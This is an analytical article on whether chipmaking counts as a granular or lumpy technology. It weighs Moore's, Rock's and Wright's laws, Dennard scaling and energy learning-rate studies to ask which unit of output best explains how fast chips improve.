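# Fast-improving chips from multibillion-dollar factories: a puzzle for theories of technological granularity

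## Why fast-improving chips from costly factories are a puzzle

Technological granularity is the degree to which a technology comes in many small, cheap units that its makers can repeat. Solar panels are granular because manufacturers make millions of nearly identical ones, and a customer can buy ten or ten million. Nuclear power stations are the opposite, or "lumpy". Each one is large and costly, a tenth of one would be useless, and the world has only a few hundred. Several researchers have argued, mostly from data on energy technologies and large construction projects, that granular technologies improve faster than lumpy ones because people who make something many times get many chances to improve it.

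Computer chips fit this idea awkwardly. They are small, and the industry shipped 1.15 trillion of them in 2021, or about 145 for every person alive, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer from ASML, the Dutch company that builds chip-printing machines. Few products have improved as much. Yet the most advanced chips come from a few factories that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Whether chipmaking is granular or lumpy depends on what one counts, and so do forecasts of how quickly AI chips will get better and cheaper.

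### From design to packaged chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a network of transistors on a piece of silicon. A transistor is an electronic switch, and a single chip can hold billions of them. The A16, an Apple phone processor, has 16 billion, according to Li.

Engineers first lay out the network in software and simulate how it will behave. They then send the plans to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab often belongs to a different company. Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD design chips but own no fabs, while foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC make chips under contract for other companies (ASML, *How microchips are made*).

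The fab transfers the design to silicon using a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, shrinks the image and focuses it on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon that is now usually 300 mm wide. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the same pattern beside the first. ASML's *lithography principles* compares this process to a projector. Engineers have to draw the pattern only once, and each further copy takes a moment of machine time.

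Printing is one step in a loop that the fab repeats for each layer of a chip. According to Li, the fab first deposits a thin film of material on the wafer and coats it with resist, a substance that changes chemically where light strikes it. After exposure, the fab washes away part of the resist and etches channels into the material below. It may then bombard the exposed areas with ions, which creates the transistors by changing how well the silicon conducts. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres. Li says the whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months.

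When the layers are complete, the fab tests the chips on the wafer, and then a diamond saw cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A wafer can hold thousands of small dies or a few dozen large ones. The dies that pass go into packages, which connect them to the rest of a device and carry away their heat.

Some of the dies will not work. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, which is why fabs keep their air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside. The share of dies on a wafer that work is called the yield. A fab spends roughly the same amount on a wafer however many good dies come off it, so a higher yield lowers the cost of each good die. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 dies, each working die costs $200 at a yield of 50% and $125 at a yield of 80%.

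In the early 1960s, low yields led critics to doubt that integrated circuits had a future. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, often heard this objection while running the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that, at the time, only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors that manufacturers made worked. Critics reasoned that a circuit of eight transistors would therefore work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, or less than three in a million. Their calculation assumed that yields would stay fixed, but engineers kept raising them by finding and removing sources of defects one by one.

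Chipmakers also replace the whole manufacturing process every few years. Each generation, called a process node, is sold under a name such as 3nm or 2nm, though these names no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature on the chip. Moore (1997), in a talk to developers published as *Keynote Transcript*, said that a new generation typically shrinks the smallest features to about 0.7 of their previous size. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, the same circuit fits into about half the area, and a wafer holds about twice as many.

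### Moore's law and Rock's law

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the industry. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains how the cost of a component depends on how many share a circuit. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, so each component gets cheaper. Past a certain number, the yield drops and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per circuit that makes each one cheapest. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and observed that it had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, which implied circuits of 65,000 components by 1975.

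Thirty years later Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, reviewed the forecast for an audience of lithography specialists. The count had indeed about doubled each year up to 1975. That year Moore had attributed the gain to three causes. Dies had grown larger, because cleaner processes allowed bigger pieces of silicon at an acceptable yield. Features had become finer. The rest of the gain, which he rounded up to half, came from what he called cleverness, meaning ways of squeezing unused space out of the circuit. By 1975 there was little space left to squeeze, so he lowered the forecast to a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is how most people now state Moore's law. A popular version puts the doubling time at 18 months, but in *Gordon E. Moore*, a September 1997 interview in Scientific American, Moore denied ever having said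 that.

Moore's law is an observation about an industry, and Moore thought it had become partly self-fulfilling. Chipmakers knew the pace and knew that their rivals knew it, so they spent whatever it took to keep up. When they saw that a new generation was arriving every three years, some tried to get ahead by moving to the next one in two, and the whole industry sped up.

In 1995 a memory chip with more than four million transistors cost less than a single transistor had in 1960, even before adjusting for inflation. Moore estimated that the cost of a transistor had fallen roughly ten-million-fold. The only comparison he could find was printing, starting from when characters were chiselled into stone.

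The factories, however, became more expensive. Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. The economics blog Conversable Economist traces it to Moore, who credited Arthur Rock, an investor and member of Intel's board. In his 1995 talk, Moore said that a typical piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 when he helped found Intel in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The newer machines processed hardly any more wafers per hour, though each wafer had sixteen times the area. Plants then under construction were going to cost more than $2 billion, and Moore had come to suspect that cost would limit the pace of progress before physics did.

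He was less worried two years later. He told Scientific American that factory costs were still rising and called the sums absurd, but he saw no shortage of capital to pay them. Costs have kept rising since, and TSMC is now considering a $22.6 billion plant in Texas, as Downing (2026) reports in *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

### Wright's law and the learning rate

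Moore's law relates progress to the calendar. Theories of granularity need something different, a relation between progress and the number of times people have made a thing, and the usual choice is Wright's law. It takes its name from Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer who described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. In symbols:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here cost means the cost of making one more unit, and cumulative output is the number of units made so far. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate.

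*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a learning rate of around 22% for chip manufacturing, close to what people in the industry had long assumed. That corresponds to a b of about 0.36. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make once its manufacturer has made one million of them. At two million the cost will be $78, at four million about $61, and at eight million about $47. Each doubling cuts the cost by the same percentage but takes twice as many extra chips as the one before. The manufacturer needs one million extra chips to get from $100 to $78, and four million to get from $61 to $47.

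When an industry grows steadily, Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart. If cumulative output doubles every two years and the learning rate is 22%, cost falls by 22% every two years, so the decline looks like a simple function of time. Engineers have long noticed the similarity, and Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) restates Moore's law in terms of learning curves. The two laws lead to different forecasts when growth changes. If sales of a chip suddenly boom, a forecaster who relies on Wright's law will expect its cost to fall sooner than one who extrapolates by date.

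Wright's law also doesn't specify which unit of output to count. The choice seems obvious for aircraft, but chip output could be counted in transistors, dies, wafers or whole factories, and the arithmetic works equally well with any of them.

### Three claims that cannot all stand

The puzzle comes from putting together three claims, each of which looks reasonable alone:

1. Lumpy technologies improve slowly.
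2. Chipmaking is lumpy.
3. Chips have improved very fast.

If all three claims are about the same thing, at least one is false. The claim that chips improve quickly is the hardest to dispute, because the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of ten million over 35 years. The claim that chipmaking is lumpy also seems secure, because a fab costs billions of dollars.

A defender of granularity could soften the remaining claim, that lumpy technologies improve slowly, into a statistical tendency that allows exceptions such as chips. But chipmaking is a very large industry with one of the longest records of rapid improvement. A theory that can't account for it is a poor guide to forecasting chips, even if it works for power stations.

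The contradiction may also disappear once we specify which object the theory concerns, because the three claims may not be about the same one. The second claim is about the factory, which is lumpy, and the third is about the chip, which improves fast. If the unit counted in a theory of granularity is the chip, then chipmaking is about as granular as a technology can be, and its record supports the theory.

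This answer is attractive but too easy, because almost any technology contains something small and numerous. A nuclear reactor contains millions of small, identical pellets of uranium fuel, yet nobody concludes that nuclear power is granular. If analysts can choose the unit after seeing how fast a technology improved, they can call every fast-improving technology granular and every slow one lumpy, and the theory predicts nothing. They need a reason for choosing the unit that doesn't depend on how fast the technology improved. The natural place to look is the mechanism behind the theory. Granular technologies are supposed to improve faster because repetition gives people chances to learn, so the right unit should be whatever chipmakers learn from repeating.

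### Candidates for the unit

The chip is the obvious candidate for the granular unit because each one is small, nearly identical to its neighbours and cheap compared with the factory. In the 1997 talk, Moore's colleagues showed a wafer with 265 Pentium processors on it, so a single pass through the fab produced 265 units of output. That pass may not have given the manufacturer 265 separate chances to learn, since all the chips went through the same machines at the same settings.

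If we count factories instead, chipmaking is as lumpy as the second claim says, and its fast progress remains unexplained. A company builds few factories, each takes years and billions of dollars, and engineers may learn much about running one only by building and starting it.

The production run, the period in which a fab makes one product on one process, falls between the two. Engineers begin a run with poor yields and raise them by tracking down defects. Runs can be short. Moore told the 1997 audience that a given technology made a given product for only a couple of years before the factory needed extensive retooling, and the Pentium alone went through four process generations. A company therefore goes through many more runs than factories.

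The last candidate is the learning cycle, which is one round of changing a design or process, making it, measuring the result and deciding what to change next. A single fab may complete a great many of these cycles during its life. Time is the main limit on their number, because a wafer can take months to pass through all its steps, and engineers cannot measure the finished chip until it has.

The choice among these greatly affects a forecast, as Moore's own figures illustrate. In the 1997 talk he estimated that the number of transistors the industry sold had grown about a hundred-million-fold over a few decades, or about 27 doublings, while the average price of a transistor had dropped by almost a factor of a million. With annual sales as a rough stand-in for cumulative output, the price fell by close to 40% per doubling. Moore also liked to point out that chipmakers are in effect selling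 real estate, and that the price of finished silicon had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. With the acre of silicon as the unit, the learning rate for the same companies, fabs and years would be about zero.

The choice of unit also affects forecasts of future costs. A company that has made 10 million AI chips in two fabs might plan to make 30 million more in those fabs over the next few years. A forecaster who counts chips sees cumulative output double twice, applies a learning rate of 22%, and predicts that the cost of a chip will fall by 39%. One who counts factories predicts no fall, because there are still only two. If the unit is the production run, the forecast depends on whether the company stays with its current process, where yields have had time to rise, or moves to a new node and loses part of that gain. If the unit is the learning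 cycle, the 30 million extra chips matter only to the extent that they help engineers run more experiments or finish them sooner.

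## What theories of technological granularity claim and measure

The claim that lumpy technologies improve slowly comes mostly from research on energy. Climate policy gave researchers a reason to ask which technologies could become cheap quickly, and they could study energy technologies of every size, from smart thermostats to nuclear power stations.

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) calls a technology granular when its units are small in capacity (megawatts), cheap and easy to divide, so that people get more of it by adding units instead of building bigger ones. The paper treats granular and lumpy as the two ends of a continuum. Unit size and unit cost are so closely correlated in its sample that it uses either one to measure granularity. Both measures describe what someone buys and installs, such as a heat pump or a power station,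 and leave out the factory that made the heat pump.

The main mechanism is repetition, since a given budget buys more chances to learn if each unit is cheap. Wilson and colleagues add several other advantages. Cheap units have shorter lifetimes, so improved versions can replace them sooner. They also tend to have fewer parts, so engineers have less to coordinate when they change something, although chips, which can have billions of transistors, are an exception. Investors also face less risk. In data on 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to grow with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants but to shrink for solar and wind farms, which builders assemble from standard units.

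Repetition is the only one of these mechanisms that corresponds directly to Wright's law. Short lifetimes affect how soon an improvement reaches the market, and low risk affects how easy a project is to finance. A technology can have one of these advantages without the others.

### Learning rates and unit size

Energy researchers usually define the learning rate as the fall in cost per megawatt for each doubling of cumulative capacity. But capacity can double because manufacturers make more units or because they make each unit bigger, and bigger units often cost less per megawatt even without any learning.

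Suppose a company has built 100 one-megawatt wind turbines at $1 million each. It then builds 50 two-megawatt turbines at $1.6 million each, because a turbine with twice the capacity needs less than twice the material. Cumulative capacity has doubled from 100 to 200 megawatts and the cost per megawatt has fallen from $1 million to $800,000, so the conventional learning rate is 20%. The company could have made the same saving by building large turbines from the start. Wilson and colleagues therefore also report a "descaled" learning rate, zero in this example, which excludes the savings from larger units and is measured per doubling in the number of units.

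They plotted both rates against unit size. Technologies with smaller units tended to have faster learning in both plots, and the R² was 0.33 in each, so size accounts for a third of the variation in learning rates. The pattern also holds for the descaled rates, so it is not just a by-product of counting megawatts. The descaled result is less certain because it rests on fewer technologies. Its p-value is 0.025, compared with 0.0007 for the conventional result.

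Wilson and colleagues warn that each plot compares only two variables and omits others that may matter. They attribute the weak fits partly to the variety of technologies and markets in the sample. The lowest points on both plots are nuclear power, which became more expensive with experience, and flue gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power-station exhaust. In a small sample, such extreme points can change the slope of the fitted line.

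Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, ran a similar test on 41 technologies, using learning rates from earlier studies. The rates ranged from −2% for pumped hydroelectric storage to 39% for central air conditioners, and averaged 1.5 percentage points higher for each tenfold reduction in unit size. This can lead to large differences in cost because unit sizes span many orders of magnitude and differences in learning rates compound. They calculate that a technology that grows from one megawatt to one terawatt of cumulative capacity (about 20 doublings) ends up more than four times as expensive with a learning rate of 11% as with one of 17%.

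The R² here was only 0.22, and unit size is correlated with what a technology is for. Technologies that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, are much smaller than those that supply it, and they had an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 10% for supply technologies. Sweerts and colleagues acknowledge that fitting separate curves to demand, storage and supply technologies raises doubts about comparing all of them on one line. The apparent effect of size may come from some other difference between, for example, air conditioners and power stations.

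They conclude only that unit size might be related to learning. The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, reproduced the plot in its Sixth Assessment Report and made a firmer claim in the caption, that learning from small granular technologies outperforms learning from larger supply-side ones.

Both studies also give each technology a single learning rate, as if the rate were fixed. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues followed technologies through successive growth phases in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*. The learning rate rose in 35 of 49 cases when a technology moved from its formative phase into accelerating growth. Some of the difference between two technologies' learning rates may therefore come from the phase in which researchers measured each one.

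### Design complexity and customization

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) classify technologies by design complexity and by how much builders have to customize them for each site or user. They use these two characteristics, rather than size, to explain differences in learning.

In David Roberts's podcast interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested a simple way to judge complexity, by whether upgrading one component means changing many others. Engineers can put a bigger battery of the same voltage in a phone without changing anything else, but a wind turbine with longer blades may eventually fall apart. Counting parts would not capture this difference, since a phone has many components but is still simple in Schmidt's sense. Customization is easier to see. A solar panel looks much the same in India and Switzerland, whereas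 the insulation of an old building depends on the building.

On this view, simple, standard products such as solar panels and LEDs should improve fastest, and complex, site-specific ones such as nuclear power stations slowest. Malhotra and Schmidt compared 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university. They argue that engineers can hardly simulate a highly complex design or test it in a laboratory, so refining it takes a long time.

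Schmidt also told Roberts about a result, unpublished at the time, that bears more directly on chips. Fast learning seems to require some complexity in manufacturing. Stone axes and solar panels are both simple products, but making an axe takes perhaps five steps, which leave little to improve, while making a solar panel takes hundreds. Most of the innovation in solar panels came in those manufacturing steps. Manufacturers learned to slice silicon into thinner wafers, for example, and to waste less of it. They could also change a production line and keep producing, while the builders of a power station had to wait for the next station to try an improvement.

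Making a chip takes thousands of steps, so there should be even more to improve. If Schmidt is right, though, a product's small size and simplicity matter partly because they allow a long, adjustable production process, where much of the learning takes place.

Analysts still have to judge which category a technology belongs in. Malhotra and Schmidt call for replicable measures of complexity and customization.

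### Cost overruns and "modular natives"

The largest dataset in this literature covers 11,011 construction and other projects of 23 types. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, used it to compare actual with budgeted costs. They define a modular native as a basic building block that is modular from its conception, such as a solar cell or a shipping container, and predict that projects built from such blocks will be less risky. Projects of the four types that qualified (solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines) ran over budget by 12% on average, compared with 54% for the other 19 types.

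The groups also differed in how often overruns became extreme. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the projects that went over budget. In this distribution, the probability that the ratio of actual to budgeted cost exceeds some value x follows a power law:

P(ratio > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The estimated α is 2.63 for modular natives and 0.97 for the rest. At 2.63, projects that exceed a given ratio are about six times as common as projects that exceed twice that ratio. At 0.97, they are only about twice as common, so very large overruns are to be expected. A Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less has no finite mean, so the average of past projects is a poor guide to the next one. The estimate of 0.97 is just below that threshold.

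These differences depend on how Flyvbjerg and colleagues grouped the projects. They ranked the 23 types by average overrun, observed that the types with the smallest overruns were modular, and then classified the top four as modular natives. They give engineering reasons, such as the repeated pipes, valves and pumps in a pipeline, and acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of modularity. But any group taken from the top of a ranking will have a better average than the rest, whatever the cause.

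The cut-off also separates two types of project with nearly the same average overrun, pipelines at 14% and roads at 15%. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 projects in the modular group, and solar power only 41. In the other group, slightly more than half the projects are in IT, and it is far from obvious that IT systems are less modular than pipelines. Without the IT projects, that group's average overrun would be about 33% instead of 54%.

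Even with a better grouping, the study would reveal little about how fast technology improves. A project can come in on budget or far over it whether or not its technology is better than its predecessor's. Flyvbjerg and colleagues leave the relation between modularity and learning rates to future research. None of their 23 categories is for fabs, so the results also do not show whether chipmakers build their factories on budget.

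### Small products from large factories

Wilson and colleagues recognize that granular products often come from big plants. They attribute part of the fast learning of small technologies to large production runs of standardized products. They cite an estimate by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) that order-of-magnitude increases in the output of solar factories explain over a third of the fall in solar module costs from 2001 to 2012. Solar panels, the standard example of a granular technology, therefore became cheap partly because their factories became lumpier. Sweerts and colleagues make the same point about batteries and fuel cells.

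Larger units can also make lumpy technologies cheaper. Another study that Wilson and colleagues cite attributes almost three quarters of the cost reductions in US coal power between 1908 and 1970 to larger plants. Coal power was already lumpy, and it got cheaper for decades as it became lumpier, so the first claim of the puzzle is at best a tendency.

Descaling removes the savings from building a larger power station but keeps the savings from building a larger panel factory, because each panel stays about the same size. Some of the measured advantage of small products could therefore come from economies of scale in their factories. Researchers would have to correct for factory size too, in solar manufacturing or in fabs, before crediting the whole advantage to repetition.

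This supports the answer that chips are granular even though fabs are lumpy. If the unit is what people deploy, a costly fab is no more a counterexample than a costly solar factory.

This reading also doesn't have to rely on hindsight. When several units work together in one facility, as the generating lines of a coal power station do, Sweerts and colleagues used the capacity of a single line. In effect, their unit is the smallest thing that does the job by itself. This rules out the fuel pellets in a nuclear reactor, because a pellet cannot generate electricity alone. Under the same convention, the unit of computing is, at least roughly, the chip. Someone could have applied this convention in 1965, before anyone knew how fast chips would improve.

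The convention identifies what customers use but doesn't connect it to learning, and manufacturers may learn from something else. If solar panels became cheap because companies built larger factories and sliced silicon better, the number of panels was partly a proxy for those changes. The same could be true of chips. A forecaster who counts chips would then go wrong whenever output grew without the changes in the fab that used to accompany it.

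### What an independent rule would need

Modules often nest inside one another, which makes it easy to pick a convenient unit. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, calls this nesting "scale-free scalability" and regards it as a strength. In a school-building programme in Nepal that Flyvbjerg helped plan, the module is first the school and then the whole district. Tesla's $5 billion battery factory in Nevada is modular too, because the company planned it as 21 blocks and could start production in the first ones while it built more. By this reasoning, a fab built in phases would be granular and one built all at once would be lumpy, even if both made the same chips on the same machines.

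The energy results would give very different forecasts for chips and for fabs. If an AI chip draws one kilowatt and the fab that makes it draws 100 megawatts, the line that Sweerts and colleagues fitted to energy technologies gives learning rates of about 18.5% for the chip and 11% for the fab. Ten doublings would cut costs by 87% at the chip's rate and by 69% at the fab's, and ten doublings of fabs would take far longer than ten doublings of chips. A line fitted to technologies such as air conditioners and power stations is not a sound basis for forecasting chips, but the gap is large enough that someone could choose the unit in hindsight to match the outcome.

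A rule that prevents this has to be based on how people learn, specifically on what engineers can change between one unit and the next and how soon they see the result. Two analysts who apply the rule to the same technology should also choose the same unit, whereas with Flyvbjerg's modules they may choose different ones.

A component's share of the total cost also matters. Manufacturers of nuclear fuel may learn a great deal from making millions of pellets, but this cannot make nuclear power cheap if pellets account for little of its cost. Finally, researchers need to test the rule on technologies that were not used to devise it.

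Schmidt's comments to Roberts about direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, come close to such a test. Forecasters have little cost data on it, and most borrow the 20 to 25% learning rate of solar panels. Schmidt objects that an air-capture plant will never be a small mass-produced object like a panel. He thinks forecasters can at least use complexity and customization to distinguish a technology with a rate of 10 or 12% from one with a rate of 20 or 25%. As companies build more plants, forecasters can check his view against the actual costs.

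An analyst may not have to settle on a single unit at all. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, describe learning curves that treat a technology as a sum of components:

total cost = a₁ × x₁^(−b₁) + a₂ × x₂^(−b₂) + …

Each component has its own cumulative output and its own learning rate. As the components with high learning rates get cheaper, those with low rates make up more of the total cost, so the learning rate of the whole technology declines even if no component's rate changes. In one analysis that Ouassou and colleagues review, one part's share of the cost of an electrolysis cell fell from 51% to 24% as output grew a thousandfold.

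Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, take this approach to plants that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They assume a learning rate of 20% for the stacks, the mass-produced units in which the reaction happens. They assume 10% for the supporting equipment and for engineering and construction, which depend more on the individual project and account for most of the cost. If stacks made up 40% of the cost of a $100 million plant, ten doublings of experience with every component would reduce the total to about $25 million. Applying the stacks' 20% rate to the whole plant would give about $11 million.

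Atouife and Jenkins also vary which stacks count as shared experience. One type of stack, known as PEM, costs about $600 per kilowatt, and halving that at a learning rate of 20% takes about 3.1 doublings of cumulative capacity. If PEM manufacturers learn from stacks of every type, that capacity has to grow from roughly 24 gigawatts to about 200. If they learn only from their own type, it has to grow from about one gigawatt to nine. Atouife and Jenkins put the necessary spending on stacks at $60 billion in the first case and $3 billion in the second, with the same learning rate in both.

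Atouife and Jenkins recommend choosing between these models using features an analyst can check in advance. Shared learning suits a standardized technology with globally integrated supply chains. Separate learning suits variants that need different materials and manufacturing processes, and local learning suits costs that are mostly labour, permits and regulation. Because Atouife and Jenkins assume the learning rates, their model can be used to measure how much a forecast depends on these choices, but not to determine which choice is correct.

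A fab has a similar mix of costs. Constructing the building requires local workers and permits, while the lithography machines come from suppliers that serve chipmakers worldwide. A forecaster could give each its own curve, but would still have to decide how much of what engineers learn from making one chip carries over to the next.

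## The chip as the unit of learning

The case for treating the chip as the unit of learning starts with how fabs print chips. A lithography machine copies one pattern across a wafer, and each copy becomes a product that someone can buy, install and replace separately. If people learn by repetition, chipmakers should learn far more than builders of power stations, because chips are small and numerous.

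### Counting the units

Take a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and makes only large AI chips, each with an area of 800 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 of these dies if no silicon went to waste. Rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, however, and the fab loses about 25 of the 88 around the edge, which leaves roughly 63. If each die has 80 billion transistors, a year's production looks like this:

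| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Fab | 1 |
| Wafers | 240,000 |
| Dies | 15 million |
| Transistors | 1.2 billion billion |

At a yield of 60%, about 9 million of the dies would work.

The number of dies also depends on what the fab makes. If it switched to phone chips of 100 mm², each wafer would hold about 640, and annual output would rise to more than 150 million. The number of "units" would grow tenfold even though the fab ran the same number of wafers through the same machines.

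Wright's law depends only on ratios of cumulative output, so large numbers alone don't imply fast learning. As long as a fab keeps making the same chip, its cumulative output of wafers, dies and transistors doubles at the same moment, and all three give the same forecast. The three counts grow at different rates only when the chip changes.

The transistor can be an especially misleading unit for measuring learning. Suppose a fab makes the same number of wafers every year at a constant cost per wafer, while engineers double the number of transistors on each wafer every two years. The cost per transistor then halves every two years. Cumulative transistor output nearly doubles over the same period, since each two-year period produces about as many transistors as all the earlier ones together. A forecaster who plots cost against cumulative output will find a learning rate of 50%, whatever caused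 the density to rise, because higher density both lowers the cost per transistor and raises the transistor count used to measure experience.

### What engineers learn from copies

If a fab's wrong settings ruin all 63 dies on a wafer, engineers learn little more from those failures than they would from one.

Copies of a chip are more useful when only some of them fail. If each die has an even chance of working, a yield estimate from one wafer of 63 dies has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a wafer of 640 smaller dies. Small dies therefore help engineers see sooner whether a change to the process has worked. In practice defects tend to cluster, which weakens this advantage. But the clusters can also be informative, because a ring of bad dies near the edge of a wafer suggests a different fault from a random scatter.

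Extra copies thus make an experiment more precise, but someone still has to run the experiment. A fab that never changed its process could print 15 million dies in a year while its engineers learned very little after the first few months.

### Why smaller components are better

Shrinking a transistor improves it, whereas shrinking a solar panel only gives manufacturers more units to practise on, because half a panel produces half as much electricity.

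Part of the reason is that components on the same chip share the cost of its silicon and package, as Moore explained in 1965. At the time, the package cost so much more than the silicon that chipmakers had little reason to improve yields on simple circuits. They could save more by putting more components into each package, until yields fell too far.

A simplified model shows how these effects combine. Suppose a chip costs C to make, has n components, and needs all of them to work. If each component works with probability q, independently of the others, then:

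cost per component in a working chip = C / (n × qⁿ)

Adding components raises n but lowers qⁿ, the yield. The cost per component is lowest when n is about 1/(1 − q). If one component in 50 fails, that is about 50 components, which was Moore's figure for 1965. Moore (1995) recalled in *1995 SPIE Speech* that the minimum was at about ten components in 1962, because yields collapsed in more complex chips. In 1965 he expected the minimum to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. In the simplified model, his forecast of 65,000 for 1975 requires engineers to cut the failure rate from one component in 50 to one in 65,000.

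Moore saw no physical barrier to raising yields as high as was worth paying for, and he thought it would take only engineering effort. On this account, chips came to have more components because engineers had learned how to prevent defects. The growing number of components was a result of that learning, so it can't also explain it.

Finer patterns made room for the extra components. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that the lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. If the spaces between the lines shrink by the same factor, a fivefold reduction fits 25 times as many components into the same area.

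### Dennard scaling and its end

Smaller transistors can also be faster without making the chip hotter. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it would still behave like the larger one. Engineers divide the voltages and all the transistor's dimensions, including the thickness of its layers, by a factor κ. They multiply the concentration of doping atoms, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, by κ. Because voltage and distance fall by the same factor, the strength of the electric field inside the transistor does not change.

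The benefits follow from this recipe, now known as Dennard scaling:

- The current falls by a factor of κ. Power is current times voltage, so each transistor uses κ² times less of it.
- The transistor's area also falls by κ², so the power per square millimetre stays the same.
- The transistor switches κ times as fast, because it has less charge to move.

When a new process node shrinks features to 0.7 of their previous size, κ is about 1.4. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each switches 1.4 times as fast, so a chip of the same area can do nearly three times as much computation with the same power. To test the rules, Dennard and colleagues built transistors at two scales that differed by a factor of five. When they rescaled current and voltage by the same factor, the measurements from the two scales closely matched.

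A transistor leaks a small current even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Dennard and colleagues found that, while other properties scaled with the transistor's size, shrinking it does not make leakage less sensitive to the threshold. If leakage rises tenfold for each 0.1 volts taken off the threshold, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 volts multiplies leakage by 100.

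Leakage was a minor problem while voltages were high, but by the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer reduce voltages in proportion to feature size. The chip technology company Rambus gives the same reason for the end of Dennard scaling. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, shrinking features to 0.7 times their size raises the power per square millimetre by about 40%.

Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. But transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended. Chipmakers largely stopped increasing clock speeds and turned to new materials and transistor shapes. Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted by Rambus, mentions strained silicon, metal gates and transistors with several gates.

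This episode helps to separate the two roles of smallness. In the mid-2000s, each shrink began to bring smaller gains in speed and save less power, which the physics of leakage can explain. The number of chips can't explain this change, because chipmakers were printing more than ever and so had more repetition to learn from.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, describe the advantage of shrinking with a scaling exponent. The computation per second in a given volume of chip varies as s⁻³, where s is the size of the chip's features, so making features 10% smaller raises it by 37%. A blast furnace improves as it gets bigger, because its capacity grows with its volume while its cost grows roughly with its surface area. Its capacity per dollar therefore varies as s¹, where s is now the furnace's width, and making the furnace 10% larger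 in every dimension raises capacity per dollar by only 10%. These exponents are the same whether a company makes ten units or ten million. But the exponent for chips assumes that smaller transistors are also faster, so it fits the period of Dennard scaling better than the years since.

### Improvement before commercial production

A technology can improve without being made in large numbers for sale. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies that improved quickly before they reached the market. They attribute the progress to deliberate research, in which scientists created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. In a later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, Funk credited new materials with most of the rapid gains.

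Chipmakers use all three methods and can pursue any of them in a laboratory before selling any chips. Laboratory work still involves some repetition because researchers make samples, but they make far fewer than the millions of dies that a commercial fab prints.

Funk and Magee's cases show that rapid improvement does not always require large-scale production. They cannot show how common such improvement is, because Funk and Magee looked for technologies that had improved without production. The cases also do not rule out further learning once production begins, since making one excellent transistor in a laboratory does not show that a fab can make 80 billion of them on every die.

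### Small products that improved slowly

Being small and numerous is not enough for rapid improvement either. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) fits exponential trends to the performance of 30 technologies. The annual rate in the table is the slope of the logarithm of performance over time, and dividing 0.69 by this rate gives the doubling time in years.

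| Technology | Measure of performance | Annual rate | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scanners | Resolution per second per dollar | 0.475 | 1.5 |
| CT scanners | Resolution relative to scan time | 0.367 | 1.9 |
| Processors | Transistors per die | 0.363 | 1.9 |
| LEDs | Light per lamp | 0.362 | 1.9 |
| Capacitors | Energy stored per kilogram | 0.146 | 4.7 |
| Batteries | Energy stored per kilogram | 0.070 | 9.9 |
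| Incandescent bulbs | Light per dollar | 0.045 | 15 |

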